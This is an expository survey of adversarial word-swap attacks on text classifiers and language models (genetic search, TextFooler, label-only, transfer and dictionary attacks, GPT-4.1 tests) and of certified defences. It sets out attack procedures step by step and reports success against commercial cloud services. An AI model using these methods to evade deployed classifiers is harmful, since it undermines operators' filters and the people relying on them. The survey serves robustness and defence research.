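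The comparison does not show that genetic search explains GAversary's advantage, because GAversary also sets no limit on sentence similarity and does not check the part of speech, so it has many more texts to choose from. Its average similarity score on MR, 0.84, is almost the same as BAE's 0.85, but Chiang and Lee found that such scores remain high even after bad swaps. Several of the published examples contain bad swaps: tears that "cascade over the screen" became crying that cascades "over per screen", "figures from the real-life story" became "numerals", and a "naturally dramatic" film became "naturally whopping". Singh and colleagues recommend the attack for testing models in high-stakes fields, where finding weaknesses may matter more than natural wording.

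### A search space that stays fixed

These searches can show that a model is vulnerable but not that it is safe. If the genetic attack fails after 6,000 queries, an untested variant may still work, and a stronger search might find it. Jia and colleagues mention an earlier defence in which developers used a fast attack to train a model against changes to single characters. A slower, more thorough search still fooled the model.

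A claim about every variant of a text requires an exact definition of the variants, which the original genetic attack does not provide. The attack looks up neighbours and language-model scores for the current version of the text, so one swap can change which others are allowed. It can also replace the same word several times and drift away from the original meaning.

Jia and colleagues found how far such drift can go when they considered treating all neighbouring words as a single word, so that no swap could affect the model. They grouped words connected by a chain of neighbours, and one group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A model that could not tell these words apart would be useless for classifying reviews.

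They therefore changed the genetic attack. The revised version determines the allowed replacements from the original text and lets each word change only once. It also uses a faster language model that uses more context, and it accepts a candidate only if the replacement does not make the text much less probable under this model. Unlike the original ranking, this rule can reject every candidate. The revised attack also saves time because it no longer has to rerun the language model in every generation.

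### Bounding all combinations at once

With a fixed set of replacements, Jia and colleagues could calculate a certificate, a proof that no allowed combination changes the model's answer. They used interval bound propagation, which other researchers had developed for images. For each word, the method calculates a range that contains the embeddings of all allowed replacements, then works out how far the model's output can vary within these ranges, without checking each combination.

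Suppose each embedding is a pair of numbers (a, b), and a word and its two replacements have the embeddings (0.5, 0.2), (0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3). Then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3. If the model's score is 2a − b, it must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the model answers "positive" for any score above 0, it will answer "positive" whichever of the three words the attacker uses.

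The actual scores of the three words are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The calculated range is wider because it combines the lowest first number with the highest second number, and no word has that combination. In a real network, each layer can further widen the ranges from the previous layer. If the final range includes 0, the text gets no certificate, although the model may classify every variant correctly.

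For 100 words with nine options each, the method needs 900 embeddings as input instead of 9¹⁰⁰ texts. But ordinary models give ranges that are too wide to prove anything, so Jia and colleagues also changed the training. Their models minimise a weighted sum:

(1 − κ) × ordinary error + κ × upper bound on the error under any allowed swaps

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1. The ranges start at zero width and grow to full width during training. The models also learn to transform the word embeddings so that words and their replacements fit into tighter ranges. Without this step, certified accuracy was at most 52.2%.

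Robust accuracy is the share of texts that a model classifies correctly under every allowed combination of swaps. Nobody can measure it directly, but it is at most the accuracy after a genetic attack and at least the share of texts with a certificate. The table gives both limits for IMDB. A CNN (convolutional neural network) is a type of model that analyses short runs of neighbouring words.

| Model and training | Accuracy after genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
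|---|---|---|
| CNN, ordinary training | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| CNN, random swaps in the training data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN, trained on the bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM, trained on the bound | 64.7% | 63.0% |

In the third row, the true figure is between 74.2% and 75.0%, so the genetic attack found nearly every weakness. In the second row, it could be between 0.3% and 35.2%. The search may have missed many successful combinations, or the calculated ranges may be too wide, and the two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which.

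Computing certificates is also much faster than running the genetic attack, taking 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews rather than more than three hours. The main drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered texts, which fell from 89% to 81% for the CNN on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the simplest model on SNLI. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long.

Training on the bound changed the kind of error that remained. The ordinary CNN sometimes failed after many small changes. In one review, the attack changed 15 words, including those that turned "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky". Against the CNN trained on the bound, the attack either succeeded after a couple of swaps or failed. Most of its successes were on reviews that the model had originally classified with low confidence.

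A certificate covers only the swaps on the list, so it does not rule out attacks that add a sentence or use a synonym the list omits. It also depends on the listed swaps preserving meaning. If one reverses the meaning of a review, a certified model will keep its old answer, which is now wrong, and so be overstable in Jia and Liang's sense.

### Larger models and current work

Interval bounds do not work well for deep models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not obtain a usable bound for BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers.

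*SAFER* (2020) avoids this problem by treating the model as a black box. It makes many copies of a text, randomly replaces words in each with synonyms, and takes a majority vote of the model's classifications. If the majority is large enough, it can be shown statistically that no allowed set of swaps would change the result. This gave BERT a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB, compared with 79.74% for a baseline with interval bounds. Without the vote, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the model has to run many times for each text. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* adds that the random swaps can connect unrelated words. In its comparison, SAFER gained some robustness, but its accuracy on unaltered texts dropped from 96% to 82%.

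A more recent proposal limits how sharply a model reacts to any change in its input. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, use two sets of limits. Mⱼ is the steepest slope that the output F can have with respect to the input number j, and Tⱼₖ is the fastest rate at which that slope can change as the input number k varies. If a swap changes the inputs by amounts δⱼ, then

|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

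The second sum includes pairs of changes, so it covers swaps that have a larger effect together than separately. During training, a penalty keeps both M and T small. GBM, an earlier method by two of the same researchers, used only M.

However, the formula does not make the guarantee tighter than GBM's. Mⱼ already limits the slope at every allowed input, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself as long as all points between x and x′ are allowed. Adding a second positive term can only loosen the bound. The penalty on T may still help in training because it favours models whose output changes smoothly.

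Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of up to 90.7%. They obtained this figure by attacking 1,000 texts and counting how many the model still classified correctly, so it does not prove that the model would withstand word combinations the searches did not try. They also attacked only texts that the model had already classified correctly, which is how a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions sorted by topic, could score 89.0% under the genetic attack when its accuracy on unaltered texts was 63.3%.

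Multiplying the two percentages gives this CNN an after-attack accuracy of 56% with S-GBT and 48% with GBM. S-GBT also gives the LSTM higher after-attack accuracy on both datasets. For the CNN on IMDB, S-GBT is lower, at 66% compared with 69% for GBM, because accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 90.2% to 79.4%.

Bouri and colleagues worked out the limits only for LSTMs and CNNs. They note that the penalty on T has little effect on CNNs built from ReLU units, a common component whose output is made of straight-line pieces. The slope is constant within each piece, so T is already zero almost everywhere.

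## Greedy replacement of the most important words (TextFooler)

The genetic attack randomly picks which words to change and relies on selection to keep the useful swaps. TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, first measures how much each word affects the victim model's output, then replaces words starting with the most important. This usually takes far fewer queries.

Researchers still use TextFooler to test new defences. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla-language models, calls it one of two standard baselines for word-swap attacks without gradient access. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) runs it at the default settings of the TextAttack library, which differ in some details from the original paper's.

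### Ranking the words

TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct label falls. Let F_y(x) be the probability that the victim model gives to the correct label y for the text x, and let x∖w be the text without the word w. The importance of w is

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x∖w)

If deleting the word changes the model's answer to a wrong label z, the formula adds the amount by which the score of z has risen:

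I(w) = [F_y(x) − F_y(x∖w)] + [F_z(x∖w) − F_z(x)]

With only two labels, the extra term never affects the order. Any probability one label loses goes to the other, so the term doubles the importance of words that already had the largest drops. With more labels, the term can change the order. Suppose a model gives a news item a probability of 0.60 for World, the correct label, and 0.30 for Business. Deleting one word changes these to 0.44 and 0.46, which changes the answer, so the word's importance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Deleting another word lowers World to 0.40 but leaves it highest, so that word's importance is 0.20. The first word ranks higher, even though deleting it lowers the probability of World less.

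After the ranking, TextFooler removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them would often make the text ungrammatical.

### Choosing the replacements

The attack then takes the remaining words in order of importance and does the following for each:

1. It collects up to 50 neighbours of the word from the counter-fitted embedding.
2. It drops neighbours with a different part of speech.
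3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text, drops those that make the sentence too dissimilar, and submits the others to the victim model.
4. If any candidate changes the model's answer, the attack stops. Where several do, it returns the version most similar to the original.
5. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and goes on to the next word. If no candidate lowers the score, the word stays as it was.

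The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the answer. Unlike the genetic attack, it has no cap on the share of words it may change.

The similarity check in step 3 is less strict than it sounds. Jin and colleagues describe comparing each candidate text with the original, but in their pseudocode it is compared with the version before the latest swap. TextAttack does the same, so small changes can accumulate, as in BAE. TextAttack also compares only a 15-word window and skips the check for shorter texts, which include most SNLI hypotheses. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, however, the original program has a bug that makes the check stricter. It doesn't divide an angle by π, so it accepts sentence vectors only up to about 29° apart, whereas the same limit with the division would allow 90°.

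### A short review with invented scores

Suppose a classifier gives the review "A tedious film with clumsy dialogue and a weak ending" a 0.92 probability of being negative. All the scores in this example are invented. Deleting the six words that are not stop words gives these results:

| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| tedious | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| clumsy | 0.74 | 0.18 |
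| weak | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| dialogue | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| ending | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| film | 0.93 | −0.01 |

The ranking takes 11 queries, one for the full review and one for each of its ten words. The ten include stop words, since the attack discards them only after the ranking.

TextFooler starts with "tedious". Suppose four candidates pass the filters: "boring" gives 0.90, "monotonous" 0.81, "tiresome" 0.72 and "laborious" 0.58. The classifier still labels the review negative in every case, so the attack keeps "laborious", which has the lowest score. "Boring" is the better synonym, but at this stage the attack chooses by score alone.

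The attack next tries three replacements for "clumsy". "Awkward" gives a score of 0.55, "ungainly" 0.41 and "gauche" 0.36. The classifier labels the review positive with either of the last two. The attack chooses "ungainly" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original, with a similarity of 0.93 against 0.90 for "gauche", even though "gauche" lowers the score more. The result is "A laborious film with ungainly dialogue and a weak ending", with two of ten words changed and no attempt to replace "weak".

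The total is 11 + 4 + 3 = 18 queries. If all six words had 50 usable candidates and none changed the answer, the attack would need 11 + 6 × 50 = 311 queries.

The method is greedy because it keeps "laborious" without checking whether another choice would work better with a later swap. It also ranks the words only once, although the importance of "clumsy" may change after "tedious" is replaced.

### Results by model and dataset

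Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset. The table gives their results for BERT. Fake News contains whole articles that the model classifies as real or fake. MultiNLI resembles SNLI but draws on fiction, speech and government reports. The success rates are calculated from the two accuracies.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | After attack | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
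|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI | 85.1% | 9.6% | 88.7% | 15.2% | 78 |

On MR, for example, the success rate is 1 − 11.5/86.0, or 86.6%.

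The percentages of changed words correspond to about 3 words in an MR sentence, 9 in a news item, 13 in an IMDB review and 1 or 2 in an SNLI hypothesis. Short hypotheses are easy to attack because a single word often determines whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

Against BERT, the attack makes about five to eight queries per word of text. Many of these queries come from testing every candidate for a word even after one has succeeded. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) instead tests synonyms from the most to the least similar and stops at the first that changes the model's answer.

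Older models did worse than BERT on all five classification datasets. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after the attack.

| Model | MR | IMDB | Yelp | AG News | Fake News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 78.0% → 2.8% | 89.2% → 0.0% | 93.8% → 1.1% | 91.5% → 1.5% | 96.7% → 15.9% |
| LSTM | 80.7% → 3.1% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.0% → 16.4% |
| BERT | 86.0% → 11.5% | 90.9% → 13.6% | 97.0% → 6.6% | 94.2% → 12.5% | 97.8% → 19.3% |

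Pretraining helped much less on sentence pairs. On SNLI, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 3.5% and 5.1% for two earlier networks, InferSent and ESIM.

All three classifiers were most robust on Fake News. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a model label a real article as fake but much harder to make it label a fake article as real. A publisher of false stories would want the latter, so the average success rate overstates how useful the attack would be to them.

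Morris and colleagues re-ran TextFooler with TextAttack on their own trained copies of BERT. The success rates were similar to the original ones on MR (88.7%) and SNLI (96.3%) but lower on AG News (79.5%). On IMDB the attack succeeded every time, though they tried only 100 reviews. The main results therefore don't depend on one set of trained models, although individual figures can change by several points or more.

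### How much the ranking contributes

To test the importance ranking, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random order and kept the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy after the attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on MR, from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News and from 4.0% to 59.2% on SNLI. The random-order attack's success rate on MR was only 21%.

The comparison shows that the ranking finds the right words when the attack can change only a few. The ranking matters less if the attack can continue through the whole text. *Searching for a Search Method* tested that case on MR with embedding neighbours, under its strict similarity rules. Random order succeeded on 17.6% of the sentences and TextFooler's ranking on 17.0%. Random order also took fewer queries, 12 instead of 29, because it doesn't need to delete each word in turn to rank them.

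The order matters more for long texts. The table shows results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with candidates that share the original word's sememes.

| How the attack orders the words | Success rate | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score drop after deletion (TextFooler) | 91.9% | 364 | 5.1% |
| Score drop combined with best swap (PWWS) | 95.1% | 1,300 | 3.1% |
| Gradient | 77.6% | 189 | 5.6% |
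| Random | 72.3% | 279 | 7.5% |

Random order wastes changes on unimportant words, so the altered reviews differ more from the originals. TextFooler ranks words by importance alone, so it can put a word near the top even when no replacement for it lowers the score much. PWWS avoids this by multiplying each word's importance by the effect of its best replacement, but this requires testing the candidates for every word in advance.

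Rankings based on removing or masking words did as well as the gradient ranking or better in 12 of 15 comparisons. This is surprising, because an attacker with the model's parameters might be expected to rank the words better. Gradients save queries, but access to the model's scores is usually enough to choose which words to attack. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) instead ranks words using LIME, a method for explaining a model's individual decisions.

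### How much the similarity check prevents

Removing the sentence-similarity check lowers BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR to 6.2% and raises the attack's success rate from 86.6% to 92.8%. The average similarity between altered and original sentences drops from 0.65 to 0.58.

Without the check, the attack also uses fewer queries (131 instead of 166) and changes fewer words (14.8% instead of 16.7%). It has more candidates to choose from for each word, so it finds a successful swap sooner and has to work through fewer words.

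On SNLI, the similarity check hardly affects the results. Accuracy after the attack is 4.0% with the check and 3.6% without it. Jin and colleagues attribute the small change in similarity scores to the sentence encoder being less sensitive to changes of meaning in short texts. A check that doesn't apply to most texts under 15 words would have the same effect.

### How people judged the altered texts

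Jin and colleagues had people judge 100 MR sentences altered to fool the LSTM and 100 SNLI hypotheses altered to fool BERT. Two native English speakers completed each task.

| Measure | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity of meaning (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Grammar of originals (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of altered texts (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.27 |

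For the similarity score, the judges called each altered text similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0).

Some of the published examples read well. "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality" became "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality", and the LSTM's prediction changed from negative to positive. But most readers would notice the change in one of the SNLI examples, where "band uniforms" was replaced to give "The boys are in band garment".

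If every label disagreement on SNLI reflects a real change in the correct answer, about one in seven of the attack's successes is not a model error, and so not an adversarial example. Some disagreements may instead be ordinary inconsistency in labelling, as in Alzantot and colleagues' study of altered reviews. When Morris and colleagues later asked independent judges a more direct question about whether the meaning was preserved, the judges gave less favourable ratings.

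### The published comparison with the genetic attack

Jin and colleagues also compared their results with those of the genetic attack.

| Dataset and attack | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genetic attack | 97.0% | 14.7% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 99.7% | 5.1% |
| SNLI, genetic attack | 70.0% | 23.0% |
| SNLI, TextFooler | 95.8% | 18.0% |

The TextFooler paper describes its comparison with the genetic attack as using the same target model and dataset. But the figures for the genetic attack match those in Alzantot and colleagues' paper, which used different victim models. On IMDB, both attacks targeted an LSTM, but each team trained its own. On SNLI, TextFooler targeted InferSent, while the genetic attack targeted a simpler network.

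The rules also favoured TextFooler, which had 50 neighbours per word instead of eight and no cap on changed words. The genetic attack worked on shortened reviews, where each swap makes up a larger share of the text. On SNLI, the genetic attack had to produce one particular wrong label, while TextFooler could succeed with any wrong label. This freedom is a considerable advantage because one swap can often change the predicted label of a sentence pair to "neutral", as Mein, Hartman and Morris (2020) observed on MultiNLI in *FireBERT*.

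Morris and colleagues found the genetic search more successful when both searches had the same constraints, so TextFooler's search cannot explain the gap in the table. TextFooler's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation.

### Transfer to other models

Texts altered to fool one model often fail to fool others. For each of three models, Jin and colleagues collected the altered texts that fooled it and tested them on the other two.

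| Dataset | Altered to fool | Accuracy of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | LSTM 84.9%, BERT 90.2% |
| IMDB | LSTM | CNN 74.9%, BERT 87.9% |
| IMDB | BERT | CNN 84.1%, LSTM 85.1% |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM 62.7%, BERT 67.7% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent 49.4%, BERT 59.3% |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent 58.2%, ESIM 54.6% |

On IMDB, the texts made against the CNN barely affect BERT, whose accuracy on unaltered reviews is 90.9%. Transfer is stronger on SNLI, where the other models get between a third and half of the texts wrong. Some of these errors may come from swaps that changed the correct answer, since a model that classifies such a sentence correctly would still be marked wrong.

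Jin and colleagues add that texts made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best, but their results give this little support. Texts made against BERT are the most effective against only one of the four older models, ESIM. The CNN loses more accuracy on texts made against the LSTM, and InferSent loses more on texts made against ESIM. For the LSTM, texts made against the CNN and BERT are almost equally effective.

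Altered texts that fool one fine-tuned BERT model can fail even against another BERT fine-tuned on the same task. Mein and colleagues fine-tuned a second BERT and tested it on texts made against the first. On IMDB, accuracy on the altered reviews was 0.2% for the targeted model and 82.7% for the new one. On MultiNLI, the figures were 2.9% and 50.1%. Many successful swaps evidently exploit quirks of one training run rather than a weakness that all BERT models share. An attacker who can't get scores from the actual target model would therefore succeed much less often with TextFooler, particularly on long texts.

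### Training on altered texts

As a defence, Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on the MR and SNLI training sets, added the texts that fooled BERT to the training data and trained the model again. A new attack then reduced BERT's accuracy to 18.7% on MR, compared with 11.5% before retraining, and to 8.3% on SNLI, compared with 4.0%. The attack also had to change more words, 21.0% instead of 16.7% on MR. The improvement is modest, and the retrained model still misclassifies most of the attacked texts.

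Updating the altered texts during training can help more. Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on 3,000 sentences from SST-2, regularly running TextFooler against the current model and training on the new results in place of the original sentences. TextFooler's success rate dropped from about 97% to 52%, and accuracy under attack rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, but accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. Accuracy under another attack, BAE, also rose, from 25.5% to 39.4%, but accuracy under HotFlip, which uses gradients, fell from 64.6% to 55.8%.

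Mein and colleagues tried two defences for BERT that need less computation. One adds training texts in which randomly chosen embedding neighbours replace the important words, which avoids running the full attack. The other has the model classify several copies of each input, with random noise added to the embedding of the most important word, and averages the results. The table shows accuracy on MultiNLI when TextFooler is run afresh against each model.

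| Defence | Unaltered texts | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 12.7% |
| Training on random swaps | 82.0% | 31.6% |
| Averaging over noisy copies | 77.7% | 46.3% |
| Both | 74.3% | 54.5% |

The model trained on random swaps scored 80.0% on stored texts made to fool an earlier BERT, but only 31.6% when TextFooler could search for new ones. The two tests used different texts, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is large. Stored AddAny passages similarly made question-answering systems look more robust than they were.

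Mein and colleagues think the noise works because it changes the scores slightly from one query to the next, so TextFooler may misjudge which words and swaps matter. But they ran TextFooler with minimal changes. An attacker who knew about the noise could submit each text several times and average the scores, though this would take more queries.

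## Attacks that see only labels or cannot query the model

TextFooler and the score-based genetic attack both rely on small changes in the victim model's confidence. *TextDecepter* (2020) points out that an operator can easily hide the confidence scores by returning only the final label. A search that starts from the original text then has almost no information to guide it. In the invented TextFooler example, deleting "tedious" lowered the probability of "negative" from 0.92 to 0.61, while deleting "film" raised it slightly. With label-only access, the attacker sees "negative" both times, so the two words look equally important.

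### Working backwards from a text that fools the model

Many label-only attacks reverse the search. They make large changes first and then undo as many as possible:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with near neighbours until the model gives a wrong answer.
2. Put the original words back, as long as the answer stays wrong.
3. For the words that remain changed, look for closer replacements that still fool the model.

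Suppose a classifier rates "A slow story with wooden acting and a flat ending" as negative. The attacker replaces three words to get "A gradual story with timber acting and a level ending", and the label changes to positive. Restoring "slow" and "flat" leaves the label positive, but restoring "wooden" turns it back to negative. The attacker keeps only "timber", then finds that "stiff" also produces a positive label and is closer to the original. The final text differs from the original in one word out of ten.

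This works without scores because the attacker measures progress by similarity to the original text, which a separate program can calculate. The attacker needs the victim model's label only to check that each version is still misclassified. In symbols, the attacker looks for the x′ with the highest Sim(x, x′) for which F(x′) ≠ y.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, combined this approach with a genetic algorithm. Their attack takes replacements from the 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours with the same part of speech, and at first changes up to 30% of the words. It then restores as many original words as it can, and evolves a population of 30 texts for up to 100 generations. Fitness is similarity to the original text, rather than the probability of the wrong label, which Alzantot and colleagues used. Mutation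 restores an original word or finds a closer replacement, and the attack discards any child that no longer fools the model.

The table compares the results with the published figures for TextFooler. The victim is BERT.

| Dataset | Accuracy after TextFooler | Accuracy after label-only attack | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 7.4% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
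| IMDB | 13.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| AG News | 12.5% | 5.8% | 22.0% | 12.2% |
| SNLI | 4.0% | 5.2% | 18.5% | 16.7% |

The label-only attack succeeds on 91% to 99% of the texts and changes fewer words than TextFooler, although it gets less information from the model. One reason is that TextFooler stops at its first success, while the label-only attack keeps improving the text after it succeeds. On IMDB, the starting texts differed from the originals in 20.1% of their words. Restoring original words reduced this to 6.0%, and the genetic search then reduced it to 3.1%.

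The comparison does not include query counts, because Maheshwary and colleagues do not report them. Their settings allow up to 25 mutations at each changed position, and each mutation can test the original word and 50 neighbours. The attack can therefore use up to 1,275 queries per changed word, not counting those that test new children.

The attack also maximises similarity without setting a minimum, and on SNLI the average was only 0.45. In one published example, the premise says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the attack changes "ski resorts" in the hypothesis to "skating resorts". The model's answer changes from entailment to neutral, which is arguably the correct label for the new hypothesis. Human judges nevertheless gave the original label to 92% of the altered SNLI texts they checked and 96% of the IMDB texts.

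### Label-only attacks under a query limit

More recent studies limit the number of queries. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) compared seven label-only attacks, allowing at most 1,000 queries per text and 10% of words changed, and requiring a sentence similarity of at least 0.9. HQA-Attack, one of the strongest, starts with a text that already fools the model and brings it closer to the original. LimeAttack starts with the original text and uses a local approximation of the model to estimate which words matter.

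OASIS runs three existing attacks in turn: HQA-Attack, VIWHard and TextHacker. Each starts from the original text and can use whatever queries are left. Chen and colleagues chose this sequence by testing combinations on 100 film-review sentences. A combination can do better than the strongest attack in it because different attacks succeed on different texts. The table gives success rates against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with the average share of words changed in brackets.

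| Dataset | LimeAttack | HQA-Attack | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 31.6% (6.8%) | 43.8% (7.0%) | 44.8% (6.9%) |
| AG News | 12.9% (4.2%) | 32.5% (6.0%) | 36.8% (6.0%) |
| Yahoo! Answers | 30.6% (2.8%) | 55.6% (4.0%) | 61.2% (3.9%) |
| Yelp | 19.0% (2.4%) | 73.9% (3.9%) | 75.1% (4.0%) |

These rates are well below the genetic attack's 91% to 99%, but the rules are much stricter. Under the 10% cap, an attack can't change any word in a sentence of fewer than 10 words, and can change only one in a sentence of 10 to 19. Even so, some poor replacements pass the similarity check. One accepted SST-2 text contains the phrase "coldly are now two signs that".

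### Transfer from substitute models

An attacker can avoid most queries by running the search on other models and submitting only the finished texts. In earlier experiments with TextFooler, reviews altered to fool one model rarely fooled another. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) got much better results by attacking several substitute models at once. When the target was BERT, the substitutes were an LSTM, a CNN, and the related pretrained models ALBERT and RoBERTa.

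SEP-Attack minimises a weighted sum over the substitutes:

δ(x′) = Σₙ wₙ × (probability of the correct label − highest probability of any wrong label)

Both probabilities come from substitute n, and wₙ is its weight. The attack uses four sets of weights because nobody knows in advance which substitute most resembles the victim. For each set, it makes ten altered texts. It changes more words than the final limit allows, then undoes the changes that contribute least. From these 40 texts, it selects the ten most likely to transfer, preferring texts that still mislead the substitutes after small further changes.

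The attack counts as a success if the victim model misclassifies any of the ten texts. The table gives success rates against BERT. BBA is another attack that uses scores, and Ensemble runs TextFooler on a group of substitute models.

| Attack | Texts submitted | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (scores) | up to 100 | 47.1% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 7.1% |
| BBA (scores) | up to 100 | 61.7% | 40.5% | 44.0% | 45.4% |
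| HQA-Attack (labels) | up to 100 | 61.4% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Ensemble (transfer) | 10 | 19.1% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37.4% |
| SEP-Attack (transfer) | 10 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |

TextFooler does badly on long reviews because ranking the words takes one query per word, so it often uses up its 100 queries before trying any replacements. HQA-Attack uses only labels and does better on all four datasets, so seeing scores doesn't necessarily help an attacker with few queries.

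SEP-Attack probably transfers well because it keeps lowering the substitutes' confidence in the correct label even after they give a wrong answer, until it reaches the limit on changes. Nizar and Kobren found a similar benefit when they made AddAny continue beyond its first success. Selecting texts for transfer contributes little, since leaving it out lowers success on AG News only from 58.8% to 58.4%.

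The altered text must stay within a distance of 0.15 from the original. If this distance is the share of words changed, the attack could alter about 32 words in an average IMDB review, compared with TextFooler's 13. The main experiments measure only the success rate, so they don't show how many altered reviews a reader would still give the original label. The Yelp result is 93.0% in the main comparison but 99.1% in another table.

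Liu and colleagues also tested commercial sentiment services on 100 Yelp reviews. SEP-Attack had a success rate of 64.1% against Alibaba Cloud and 75.3% against Google Cloud. The best rival attacks with up to 100 queries reached 59.8% and 37.1%, respectively.

The attacker still needs suitable data to train substitutes that do the same task as the victim. Na and colleagues consider a harder setting in which the attacker has to train the substitute on a different dataset and gets only one attempt per text.

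### Replacements prepared in advance

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, moved most of the search to a preparation stage. They took 200 frequent words from IMDB reviews, attacked many reviews containing each word and recorded the swaps that changed the label. They then scored each swap by how much it affected the model, how often it succeeded and how much it altered the meaning.

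The result is two dictionaries, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews, because swaps rarely work in reverse. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can make a positive review look negative, but the reverse swap does not necessarily make a negative review look positive. To attack a new review, the program applies up to 30 of the highest-scoring swaps, stopping when the label changes, and then reverses any it didn't need.

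The table shows the results for BERT on IMDB reviews.

| Source of the dictionary | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim model | 98.5% | 5.4% | 29.1 |
| The victim model, after 2,000 more attacks | 99.7% | 5.4% | 27.5 |
| A similar model | 97.7% | 5.0% | 31.2 |
| A similar model, after 2,000 more attacks | 99.3% | 5.0% | 30.0 |

The query counts do not include preparation. The third row applies to an attacker who cannot practise on the victim model, and its success rate is only two points below the best. Many harmful word swaps therefore work on more than one model, although Enhos and colleagues found that the most effective replacement for a word differed between BERT and older networks.

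Comparisons with other attacks are less certain. Enhos and colleagues reported an average of 107 queries for TextFooler on IMDB, but Jin and colleagues reported 1,134. Just ranking the words of a full review would take about 216 queries, so Enhos and colleagues may have used shorter texts.

Five English teachers gave the original label to an average of 95.6 out of 100 altered texts. They rated similarity to the originals at 3.6 out of 5 and often called the wording "clunky" or "unnatural".

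### Systems without a fixed set of labels

The attacks so far assume that the model picks one label from a known list. Some classifiers return several labels for one text, and a language model may answer "happy" when the label on the list is "joy". *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents TDOA, an attack designed for such systems.

TDOA submits 50 texts to the victim model and records the labels. It converts the texts and labels into vectors and sorts them into three clusters, which should correspond to broad categories such as positive emotions, where "joy", "love" and "happy" may all fall. It then trains a substitute model to predict a text's cluster, so the substitute has a fixed set of labels even if the victim does not. The attack uses the substitute to alter each text, aiming for the cluster furthest from the text's meaning, and submits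 the best version, or the best five, to the victim.

For classifiers that return several labels, Wang and colleagues measure the average share of the original labels that the attack removes. If "joy, surprise, love" becomes "love", the attack scores two thirds. On a dataset of emotional tweets, TDOA removed 42.3% of BERT's labels with one submission per text and 67.3% with five. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the classifier, the attack changed the label of 50.3% of the tweets with one submission and 75.2% with five. These submission counts exclude the 50 texts the attack submits at the start.

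For language models, any change of label counts as a success, which is a generous definition. A change from "joy" to "happy" would qualify, as would one from "very positive" to "positive" on the film-review dataset in the same study. A language model may also give different answers to the same text, so a fair test would first measure how often the label changes on unaltered text.

### Attacks that change one word

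Many successful attacks need only one swap. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) ran three attacks on BERT and counted the successful texts in which only one word had changed. The CLARE attack uses a masked language model and can insert words as well as replace them.

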